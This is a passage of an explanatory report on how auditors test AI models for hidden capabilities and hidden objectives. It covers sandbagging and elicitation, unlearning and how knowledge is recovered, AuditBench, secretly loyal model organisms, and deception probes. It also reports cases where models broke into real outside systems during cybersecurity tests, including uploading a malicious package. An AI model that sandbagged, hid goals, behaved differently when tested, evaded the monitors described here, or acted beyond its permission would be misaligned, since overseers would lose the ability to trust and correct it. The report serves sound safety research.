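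These false alarms matter less for a rule about capabilities than they did in the game, where the auditors had to decide why a score was low. A regulator who wants to know what a model can do needs only the score after elicitation. A benign model that gains ten points from one example is also more capable than its first score suggested. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it.

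The demonstration may need to match the task being tested. Training Cedar on a science question also raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, but Oak, which sandbagged on only one test, did not improve on that test after training on demonstrations of other tasks. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't help with either model. For open-ended work such as research, a correct demonstration may not exist. Developers could instead reward good results during training, but only if somebody can judge the results reliably. A model might also perform well on tasks it recognises as training and keep sandbagging elsewhere.

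The evidence is also limited. The two games used ten model organisms in total, both sandbagging models in the final game came from a single base model (Llama 3.3 70B), and there was only one blue team. Tossing a coin for each of five models would give at most one right answer 19% of the time, so the first-phase score is poor evidence that the auditors were worse than chance. Fine-tuning's two successes out of two are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of only 22% on such models.

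It is also unclear whether real sandbagging would be easier or harder to deal with. Password-locked models may be unusually easy to restore, but a model that had to work out for itself when to underperform, as the game's models did not, might reveal this in its written reasoning.

Research since then has supported fine-tuning but made its limits more important. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes it as a strong method and the most widely adopted one. But *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses model organisms trained with the known elicitation methods in mind, which makes the test harder. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) says that understanding how sandbagging works can help auditors expose it and bad actors protect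 it. A method that worked on earlier model organisms may therefore fail against a developer who knows this research.

### Telling hidden knowledge from new knowledge

Fine-tuning is an imperfect test of a model's existing capabilities because it can teach the model something new. If a model answers questions about viruses after training on virology papers, the knowledge may have come from the papers.

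Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way round this for facts. They first define removal exactly. Suppose a model has unlearned the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, which was 1948. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from the ordinary randomness of training. Let *Y* be the answer, θ the original weights and *U* the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact if and only if

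$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This is a clear statement of an internal requirement, but nobody can check it directly. Deeb and Roger estimate it as follows:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of historical events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
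3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts (628 of them).
4. Test it on the remaining 157.

The retraining contains no information about the last fifth of the questions, so if the model can answer them afterward, the answers must already have been in its weights. As a check, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays. It got at most 31.2% of the held-out birthdays right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

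They tested three unlearning methods, mostly on Llama 3 8B. When unlearning left the model's other abilities nearly intact, retraining the unlearned models brought their accuracy on facts from the original training back to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining, so most of the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed. The percentage includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80%, for example, an 88% recovery would mean a score of about 70%, which would retain roughly 83% of the original's advantage over guessing.

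The invented birthdays were an exception. The researchers had to teach them to the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them, and two of the three methods then kept recovery below 35%, close to what guessing would give. A developer who demonstrates an unlearning method on facts added by fine-tuning may therefore make the method look better than it is.

If retraining recovered nothing, that wouldn't prove the information had been removed. Deeb and Roger note that if a model hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. They built a model that hid certain birthdays while still giving others, and retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%. They are unsure how well this result carries over to more natural cases.

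The method also works only for independent facts. Deeb and Roger give programming as an example of a skill they couldn't test this way, because practice on some programming tasks helps with the rest. The same is probably true of attacking computer networks. For skills like these, auditors have no equally clean way to tell whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it.

### How quickly unlearned knowledge comes back

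Che and colleagues compared many more unlearning methods. They used eight to produce 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, then tried to bring back the unlearned knowledge with eleven attacks. Five attacks changed only the input, and the other six tampered with the model's activations or weights. They tested for the knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats.

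The results for the original model and four of the unlearning methods were:

| Model | Score before attacks | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Black-box tests can be misleading about whether a model has lost knowledge. After representation rerouting, one model scored almost exactly what guessing would give, kept nearly all of its general ability, and gained only two points from the best of five input attacks. An auditor limited to outputs would have had good reason to think that the knowledge was gone, but tampering with the model brought the score back to 66%.

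TAR was the most resistant method, but it often left its models struggling to write fluently and lowered their score on a conversation test from 0.78 to 0.12.

Fine-tuning was especially effective. The attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Some of these attacks trained on the kind of biology papers the models had unlearned, so part of the gain could be new learning. Deeb and Roger's held-out questions make it unlikely that new learning explains most of the gain, since they also tested RMU.

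O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who explain that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. A little more fine-tuning can then remove the wrapper. Sometimes changing the prompt is enough to recover what was suppressed. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examines six unlearning methods and reports that emphasising relevant keywords in the prompt often revived the knowledge they were meant to remove. Methods that avoided this tended to damage the model more widely.

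Fine-tuning can also help an auditor who cares only about prompts, because it gives a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much capability as the best input attack. Che and colleagues then tried AISI's own attacks, which most of the research team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. If fine-tuning recovers nothing, prompting probably won't either. Fine-tuning is the closest thing auditors have to an upper bound on what prompts can recover, but the evidence comes from variants of one fairly small model, and the pattern failed for five of them.

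### Models that never learned

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. They filtered the data with a keyword search and, in one version, a classifier that checked part of what the search had flagged. The strictest filter removed between 8% and 10% of the documents. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

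They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. In the other study, 16 steps undid unlearning, but the two studies trained different models in different ways, so the step counts aren't directly comparable.

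Deeb and Roger object that in relearning tests, the number of steps a model needs to relearn something is hard to interpret without a baseline. Filtered models could serve as the baseline here too, although they are as expensive to train as in membership inference. If an unlearned model relearns the material far faster than a filtered model of the same design, some of the knowledge was probably still there.

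Even a filtered model can be said to lack the knowledge only up to a certain amount of further training by an attacker. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of the 550 billion on which O'Brien and colleagues trained each model, and a determined attacker could train on more. Low scores on harmless proxy questions are also indirect evidence about real weapons work. The largest models are far bigger than these and might work out some missing facts from general biology.

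Filtered models could still use the relevant text when it was in the prompt, as it would be if a search tool had retrieved it. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. A filtered model might therefore satisfy a rule about what its weights contain, even if connecting it to the internet creates a system that breaks a rule about what the system can do.

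### What an honest certificate can say

No test described here can certify that a model lacks a capability under every method of elicitation. The strongest honest statement is that a named team did not elicit the capability with stated methods, a stated budget and stated access. To be useful, such a certificate should give:

- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards and refusals were off;
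- the auditors' access, including whether they could fine-tune the model;
- the prompts, tools, scaffolding and demonstrations they used;
- the limits on time, money and training steps;
- the number of attempts and the best result;
- how often the same methods uncovered a capability that the auditors knew to be present in a model organism.

Shared toolkits make the methods easier to describe and repeat. *TamperBench* (2026) collects fine-tuning and other tampering attacks in one framework, with standard measures of harmful behaviour and general ability.

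The last item on the list gives the certificate an error rate. To show with 95% confidence that a method uncovers at least 95% of hidden capabilities, an auditor needs the method to succeed on 59 model organisms in a row. With only the two successes from the sandbagging game, a cautious auditor would assume a detection rate of 22%. If that auditor started with even odds that a model was hiding a capability, a negative result would lower the probability only to 44%. Both calculations assume that real cases resemble the model organisms, which testing more model organisms cannot establish.

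Developers sometimes handle this uncertainty by treating a model as dangerous unless they can show that it is safe. OpenAI says that a model reaches its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. After preliminary tests of Astra, the company wrote that it "cannot rule out" that level. A developer can honestly say this and apply the stricter safeguards without having demonstrated the full capability.

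Ruling out a level is harder. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at the level below, "High". Sol's failures on AISI's network are consistent with that rating, but they show only that Sol, working alone with its safeguards off, didn't get in during the attempts AISI ran.

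## Can tests show that a model has no hidden objective?

A test for a hidden objective produces replies that someone has to interpret, whereas a capability test produces a score. The right interpretation depends on what "objective" means in the rule.

### Three meanings of "hidden objective"

A rule might forbid a disposition, whatever its cause. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, such as an assistant's tendency to recommend its developer's products whenever a user mentions money. The assistant's replies are direct evidence of this tendency, and the usual error bounds for output tests apply if the test conversations resemble real ones.

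A rule might instead forbid a goal represented inside the model. Such a goal would be a pattern in the model's activations that encodes an outcome, such as higher revenue, and guides its choices across many situations. To find one, an auditor would need to read the activations, change the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes too. The model's replies are only indirect evidence, because a habit could produce the same text without any such goal.

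The rule might also forbid anyone from deliberately training a goal into the model. This concerns how the model was trained, so the best evidence comes from the training data, the code and the staff.

A model can break one of these rules and comply with another. If a developer tries to train a loyalty into a model and fails, only the ban on deliberate training applies. Flawed training can produce a harmful disposition that nobody intended. OpenAI's commitment that its assistant must not adopt or pursue other goals seems to cover both represented goals and dispositions, regardless of who put them there.

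### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour. This is difficult mainly because many objectives usually explain the same behaviour. An objective that values all outcomes equally is compatible with any behaviour, because it makes no action better than another.

Suppose a shop's assistant recommends one of two laptops, and λ is the weight it gives to the shop's commission. It picks the laptop with the higher value of

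$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{benefit to the customer} + \lambda\times\text{commission}$$

If laptop A is better for the customer and also pays the higher commission, the assistant recommends A for every λ from 0 to 1, so an auditor cannot infer λ from even a thousand such recommendations.

An auditor can learn more by changing the commissions. Suppose A benefits the customer by 2 units more than B, but B now pays 2 units more commission. If the assistant still recommends A, λ is at most 0.5. If it still recommends A when B pays 18 units more, λ is at most 0.1. Larger differences lower this limit, but it never reaches zero. This method assumes that the objective has this form, that the assistant always picks the best option under it, and that the assistant treats the test like a real sale.

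Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, questions the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. The paper uses "normative indistinguishability" for cases where different objectives give an evaluator exactly the same evidence. Its main theorem has three premises:

1. The auditor can observe only a finite set of possible interactions.
2. A model can adjust its behaviour to clues that it is being tested.
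3. Two objectives exist that lead to the same behaviour in every interaction the auditor can observe, and to different behaviour elsewhere.

The conclusion is that no test confined to those interactions can identify the model's objective.

The theorem follows almost entirely from the third premise, which already assumes that the auditor can't tell the two objectives apart. The proof doesn't need the second premise. The theorem doesn't show how often training produces a model with the bad objective. If the good objective was a million times more likely than the bad one before the test, it still is afterwards, though only evidence about the training could justify such odds.

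The first premise matters less if auditors can sample from real traffic, where any common difference will appear. The second premise is plausible for language models. Santos-Grueiro trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt clearly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one. This proves that such models are possible but doesn't show that they are common.

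Even a failure outside the test may not show that a model has a hidden objective. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to cross a grid containing lava, and every test layout has guardrails beside the bridge. One agent has learned to follow guardrails and gets lost without them. Another has the objective of taking the shortest route, and takes the safe one only when guardrails suggest that it is being tested. Both agents pass the tests and can end up in the lava later. A ban on the disposition to pass tests and fail later would cover both agents, although only the second has a hidden objective.

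The paper also has a more encouraging result. Let *I* be the amount of information (in nats) that the available clues carry about whether the model is in a test or in real use, when the two are equally likely. Let *V* be the largest difference between test and real use in the probability of any kind of action. Then

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}$$

If the clues allow a correct guess 60% of the time, *I* is about 0.02 and *V* is at most about 0.2. Something the model does in 1% of tests would then happen in at most 21% of real interactions. If the clues allow a correct guess only 51% of the time, the limit falls to 3%. Making tests more realistic can therefore provide a guarantee that running more tests of the same kind can't. But *I* is hard to measure, because a model may pick up clues that the auditor's own methods miss.

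### AuditBench: 56 models with something to find

To test how well auditors do in practice, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety, or trying to make users emotionally attached. The researchers instilled each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. They built one model for each combination of behaviour and training methods.

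The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until the agent itself had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if another AI model judged any of the guesses correct. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
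| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with help from a second AI model | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue raw text, with the same help | 58.0% |
| Adjusting the activations towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, but ordinary chat services rarely offer them. They worked because a second AI model wrote many varied prompts. Without that model, the same techniques did no better than chat, and the agent often didn't use them properly. In two-thirds of the runs where raw text completion was available, the agent never tried it.

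One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it. When the tool made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different laboratories and identified the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 runs on each of two models.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. For models that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training against confessing, white-box tools lowered it by between three and four percentage points. Even where they helped, the best black-box tools did better.

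Sheshadri and colleagues call one reason for this the "tool-to-agent gap". A tool may produce relevant evidence that the agent ignores, misreads or can't turn into the right guess. When the agent audited a model that cheated on impossible programming problems, one tool pointed to features of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking the model generic coding questions. The low white-box scores therefore partly reflect this agent's limits, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence.

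How the models were trained affected the agent's success rate about as much as which tool it used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of audits in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is most like a future model with a real hidden objective.

Most of the 14 behaviours are also dispositions rather than goals. For example, one model becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The benchmark gives credit for describing what a model does, so a high score wouldn't show that auditors can find represented goals.

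### The missing clean models

All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so AuditBench can't measure false alarms. The agent works on the premise that there is something to find and always makes ten guesses, so it would make ten guesses about a clean model too.

False alarms seem likely to be a problem. Models adjusted towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. However, a finding that doesn't match the planted behaviour may still be correct. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned the audit transcripts and found that many models also wrote imaginary replies from the user because of a mistake in the training data. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

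Suppose an auditor could turn the method into a yes-or-no verdict with a 58% detection rate and no false alarms. If the probability of a hidden behaviour was 50% before the test, a clean verdict would lower it to 30%. If the method detected only 22.2% of hidden behaviours, as in the hardest group, and also flagged 20% of models without one, a clean verdict would lower the probability only to 49%.

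### A loyalty that appears only in the right conversation

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied model organisms secretly loyal to a particular politician, as well as clean models. They made the loyal models in three sizes. If a user had extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the loyal models encouraged the user to act, even with sabotage or violence. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

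The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met both conditions. It appeared in at most one in 40 conversations where the user's views didn't match, and at most one in 100 where a different politician would benefit.

The auditors used five fixed black-box techniques, including direct questions and starting the model's reply for it. They detected the loyalty in 0% of attempts when they knew only that models can have hidden objectives or secret loyalties, and still in 0% when they also knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. Once they knew the politician's name, they detected it in 0% to 17% of attempts, depending on the model and technique. They raised no false alarms on the clean models.

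Each rate comes from only 30 replies, three to each of ten prompts. Even if the replies were independent, a 0% result would be consistent with a true detection rate of up to 9.5%. A technique with that detection rate would still be a poor basis for a certificate.

Automated audits with Petri did no better at first. When the auditors knew both the politician and the trigger, the behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of the trained models' conversations. But the smallest clean model gave replies that looked loyal in 70%, because the prompts were so extreme that it sometimes went along with them. An auditor has to compare replies about different politicians to distinguish loyalty to one of them from a general willingness to agree. In tests using the fixed techniques and full knowledge of the trigger, the medium-sized model showed the behaviour in 18% of attempts for the politician it was loyal to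 and 4% to 8% for four others.

An auditor could run this comparison for every plausible politician and trigger, but with 200 politicians, 50 triggers and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take 200,000 conversations. The search would still fail if the right politician or trigger was missing from the list.

Inspecting the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how concerning each conversation was in random samples of 100 from three training datasets, without knowing which politician was involved. In the dataset with 12.5% planted conversations, five of the seven conversations with the highest concern rating were planted. The figures were three of five at 6.25% and one of three at 3.125%. These counts are very small, but a person can easily deal with false alarms by reading the flagged conversations.

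This evidence is directly relevant to whether someone trained an objective into the model, but it requires outside-the-box access to the complete training data. The planted conversations here were also about extremist acts, which stand out, and Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker could use data that looks harmless.

### When a model mistakes reality for a test

In July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth incident. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. This problem is the opposite of the usual worry about models that recognise tests, which is that they will behave well only while someone is testing them.

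Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) treats Claude Mythos 5's case as the most worrying. While looking for a way into a fictional company, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet around it as a simulation.

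Anthropic then recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the model reasoned that at least part of the situation was fake, this time correctly. A model that behaves badly only when it has correctly recognised a simulation may be safer in real use than in these tests. But Mythos 5 had already made the same judgement wrongly on the real internet, so an auditor can't assume that recognising tests biases the results in one direction.

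Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports published with its models, had described milder cases of models explaining away inconvenient facts. In a business test, for example, Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices after calling the practice unethical. According to Anthropic, the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows that its newer models still sometimes reason this way, but much less than older ones. The card for Mythos 5 also gives evidence that models don't write down everything that affects their answers. Counting how often a model's reasoning mentions a test may therefore underestimate how often the model recognises one.

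Anthropic did not learn from any of this testing that Mythos 5 might do something so serious. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems.

### What supports a judgment about concealment?

Anthropic concluded that the models never tried to conceal evidence of their actions, and that it found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. The claim about actions is easier to support, because investigators could read the full record of the seven runs involved. The claim about goals needs evidence of why the models acted as they did. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used four methods:

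| Method | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's reasoning | It treated new evidence as part of a simulation in 72% of actions and clearly as real in 1% | The reasoning may leave things out |
| Asking questions partway through | The model admitted possible harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when told the answer was private | The wording of a question changes the answer |
| Editing the record and rerunning the model | Stronger signs of reality changed what the model wrote but not what it did | Each rerun starts from a record that already contains the model's earlier actions |
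| Reading activations | In 44 of 234 actions where the text mentioned a simulation, a tool found signs of "this is real" | The tool can invent explanations |

When separate copies of Mythos 5 were given the same evidence one piece at a time, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. The model could therefore recognise most of this evidence as real, but something about the task led it to a different conclusion. This result and the private answers raise doubts about whether the model's stated beliefs were genuine. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and calls the activation results inconclusive on their own.

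In July the company accepted the models' own explanation that the targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that interpretation and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written. One of its automated monitors made a similar mistake, flagging about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning and about 50% when it didn't.

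The edited reruns are the best evidence about objectives because they change one possible cause at a time. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In reruns from that part of the record, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The model seems to have assumed without justification that it had permission.

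Another model was partway through its task when its target shut down. In reruns where the instructions let the model give up without a penalty, it did so every time within four turns of discovering the shutdown. That would be odd if the model had been using the task as cover for attacking other systems.

These results make recklessness in pursuit of the assigned task a better explanation than a secret goal. They don't rule out secret goals, because a goal the models had no chance to pursue in these exercises would not have shown up. The company also searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found none as serious, but it was looking for unauthorised internet access, not hidden objectives in general. It has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

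Only the activation tools need access to the model's internals. The other methods use inputs and outputs, but an outside auditor with an ordinary chat account couldn't apply them because they require the full record of each run, the model's reasoning, and the ability to restart the run from any point with edited text.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Error rates measured on model organisms apply to real models only to the extent that the two are alike. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model's activations. A goal that emerged over all of training might be spread more widely.

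Planting a flaw in a model can also damage its other abilities. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 published models that followed a hidden rule when answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a particular car. On average, the models kept 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality, but only 46.7% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Some gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, so questioning them is useless, though not because they are concealing anything.

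The damage affected what auditors could find. When Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models in a less damaging way, the models whose general abilities recovered most tended to become easier to read with a tool that translates activations into words. They then made new medical models with planted biases and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. Models biased by patients' race revealed more about the bias if they had kept more of their medical accuracy, but models biased by gender revealed less if they had kept more of their chat quality. An auditor therefore can't correct for the damage by assuming that it always makes flaws easier to find or always makes them harder to find. These are correlations, and the researchers don't claim that the damage alone caused the differences.

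*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, Google's Gemma model gave the wrong range for the numbers a short program could return in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed two of the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 replies. The researchers collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

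Some of the agents could also use one of three tools for reading activations. All three had helped auditors find planted flaws, but none improved the predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. One of these tools was the same type as the tool used to find the "this is real" signals in Mythos 5, which is another reason to give those signals little weight.

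The result may reflect the task rather than the difference between planted and natural behaviour, because predicting the effect of an edit is different from finding a hidden objective. The main experiments also used only two fairly small models. A direct comparison would need a hidden objective that nobody had planted and that researchers had confirmed by other means, which the Claude incidents didn't provide.

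## What does access to weights and activations add?

Model B, the invented network with a hospital record stored in disconnected weights, would pass any output test, but an auditor who opened its file could read the record. Real networks don't store what they have learned as readable text, so what an auditor can establish with white-box access depends on the tools for interpreting weights and activations.

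### The case against black-box audits

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was not enough. At the time, outside audits of leading models relied mainly on querying them. Google had told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as input/output auditing, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated. Their objections to black-box access included the huge number of possible inputs and the difficulty of separating a model from its filters. Researchers have since tested several of their other objections.

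One argument for access to weights and activations is that output tests can mislead. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and a developer who knows the test can pass it by correcting only the cases it covers. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) supports this argument. Its method shifts a model's activations towards a chosen concept and checks whether the model's decisions change. The method often indicated substantial bias where an output test showed little. However, a differently designed output test confirmed the bias, so evidence of it was available from outputs alone.

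Casper and colleagues also argued that explanations obtained without access to a model's internals are unreliable, because models often misdescribe their own reasoning. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested what white-box tools add when models do this. They trained 720 small models to follow hidden rules when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to break a safety policy given ten facts about the circumstances. Some models were trained to explain their rule correctly, some to explain it falsely, and some got no training in explaining it. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted others.

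When the explanations were correct, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based methods raised the agent's accuracy by three to five percentage points, while several other white-box methods gave no reliable benefit. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that black-box audits succeeded more often on medical models that mentioned their planted bias more often in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). White-box tools can therefore add the most when a model's reasons don't appear in its output, though even then they have added little so far.

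The argument for fine-tuning has held up best. Casper and colleagues said that further training could reveal dormant abilities. Such training later restored the performance of both sandbagging models in the AISI game and recovered much of the knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed.

Casper and colleagues' most ambitious argument was that understanding a model's computations could provide evidence that a failure doesn't exist, which no finite number of queries can do without further assumptions. Their example was a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than any set of sample conversations. According to a summary from Apollo Research, where several of the co-authors worked, Casper and colleagues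 consider seeing a model behave well less valuable than also understanding why it does. Requirements about a model's internals depend on this argument more than on the others, and it has the least evidence behind it.

### Searching for prompts with gradients

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any prompt makes a model produce a particular lyric *y*. For a prompt *x*, the quantity to minimise is

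$$L(x) = -\log P(y \mid x)$$

The network represents each prompt token as a list of numbers *e*. Replacing the token in position *i* with another, whose list is *e*′, changes *L* by approximately

$$(e' - e_i)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}$$

A typical search uses the gradient to rank every possible single-token replacement in a prompt, runs the model on the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. A 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows two million such replacements. One gradient calculation roughly ranks them all, whereas a black-box auditor would have to try them with little guidance. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them.

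This method suits requirements about copyrighted works and personal data, where the auditor already has the text to look for. The auditor can also use it to look for a dangerous capability by targeting the opening words of a compliant answer. It is much less useful for hidden objectives, because the auditor doesn't know which output would reveal one.

A search with enough freedom might find a prompt that spells out the lyric in disguise and would make any model produce it. The auditor should therefore run the same search on a model that wasn't trained on the lyric, as a control, or require the prompt to be much shorter than the model's output.

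An unsuccessful search for a prompt that makes the model fail proves little, since it may have stopped at a prompt that no single replacement improves. Auditors can search over activations instead. Every prompt acts through the activations, so if no possible change to them made the model fail, no prompt would either. But a search over activations can also get stuck and miss a change that would make the model fail.

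### Linear probes

A linear probe estimates from a model's activations whether some property is present. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives the standard formula for a probe that detects deception:

$$P(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations at a chosen point in the network, *w* gives each of them a weight, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. Training finds the *w* and *b* that best predict the labels on a set of examples.

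The labels for training a deception probe can come from instructions. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a model two system prompts, one telling it to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive, and supplied the same factual statement as its reply under both. They trained a probe on the model's activations to predict which instruction it had received, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't simply learn whether the statement was true.

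Natarajan and colleagues measured success by the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive reply higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. Over ten datasets, the probe built from the usual pair of instructions averaged 0.689, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after testing raised the average to 0.797. On one dataset of replies given under pressure to lie, the usual probe scored 0.374, so it tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues also cite evidence that such probes flag harmless fiction and role-play. They recommend matching the probe to the expected kind of deception, but an auditor looking for an unknown objective may not know which kind to expect.

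Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Telling FIBS* by training probes on 163,016 transcripts covering many kinds of falsehood. They asked each of eight model organisms whether it had a particular hidden goal. A model with the goal and a model without it can deny it in the same words, so the transcript alone can't show which denial is false. The probes' AUC ranged from 0.904 to 0.997 for five of the models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last.

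This is some of the best evidence that activations can reveal what replies don't, but the auditor had to name the right goal in the question. The researchers also kept only the false denials that a monitor had flagged from the model's written reasoning. The probes didn't see that reasoning, but the selection may have made the test easier. A much simpler measure, which compares the probabilities of the model admitting and denying that it answered untruthfully, did about as well as the main probe (median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908). An auditor with access to token probabilities might therefore not have needed the activations.

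One of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and behaved normally with free users. When the system prompt marked the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, with a 2% false-alarm rate. For free users it caught 2%, no better than chance. If an auditor starts with even odds that the model has the goal, a clean result lowers the probability to about 6% in a business customer's conversation but leaves it at 50% in a free user's.

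A probe with a high AUC can also miss many cases at the low false-alarm rates that auditors need. A probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUC of 0.979 for detecting falsified work by AI agents. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per harmless turn, it caught 56.8% of cases, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. At the 2% rate, a harmless run of 50 turns would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the turns were independent.

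Probes could help with other internal requirements when suitable labels exist. To check whether a model still holds a deleted person's home town, an auditor could train a probe on people who remain in the data and apply it to the activations at the deleted person's name. The probe might infer the right town from a regional surname, so the auditor would again need a comparison with a model trained without that person. A probe might also reveal a capability by finding correct answers in the activations of a model that gives wrong ones, provided the probe hasn't learned the subject from its training labels. Probes are less useful for copyright, where extraction measures the stored text directly.

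### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders don't need labelled examples. In a common version, a small network turns an activation *h* into a much longer list of features *f*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation:

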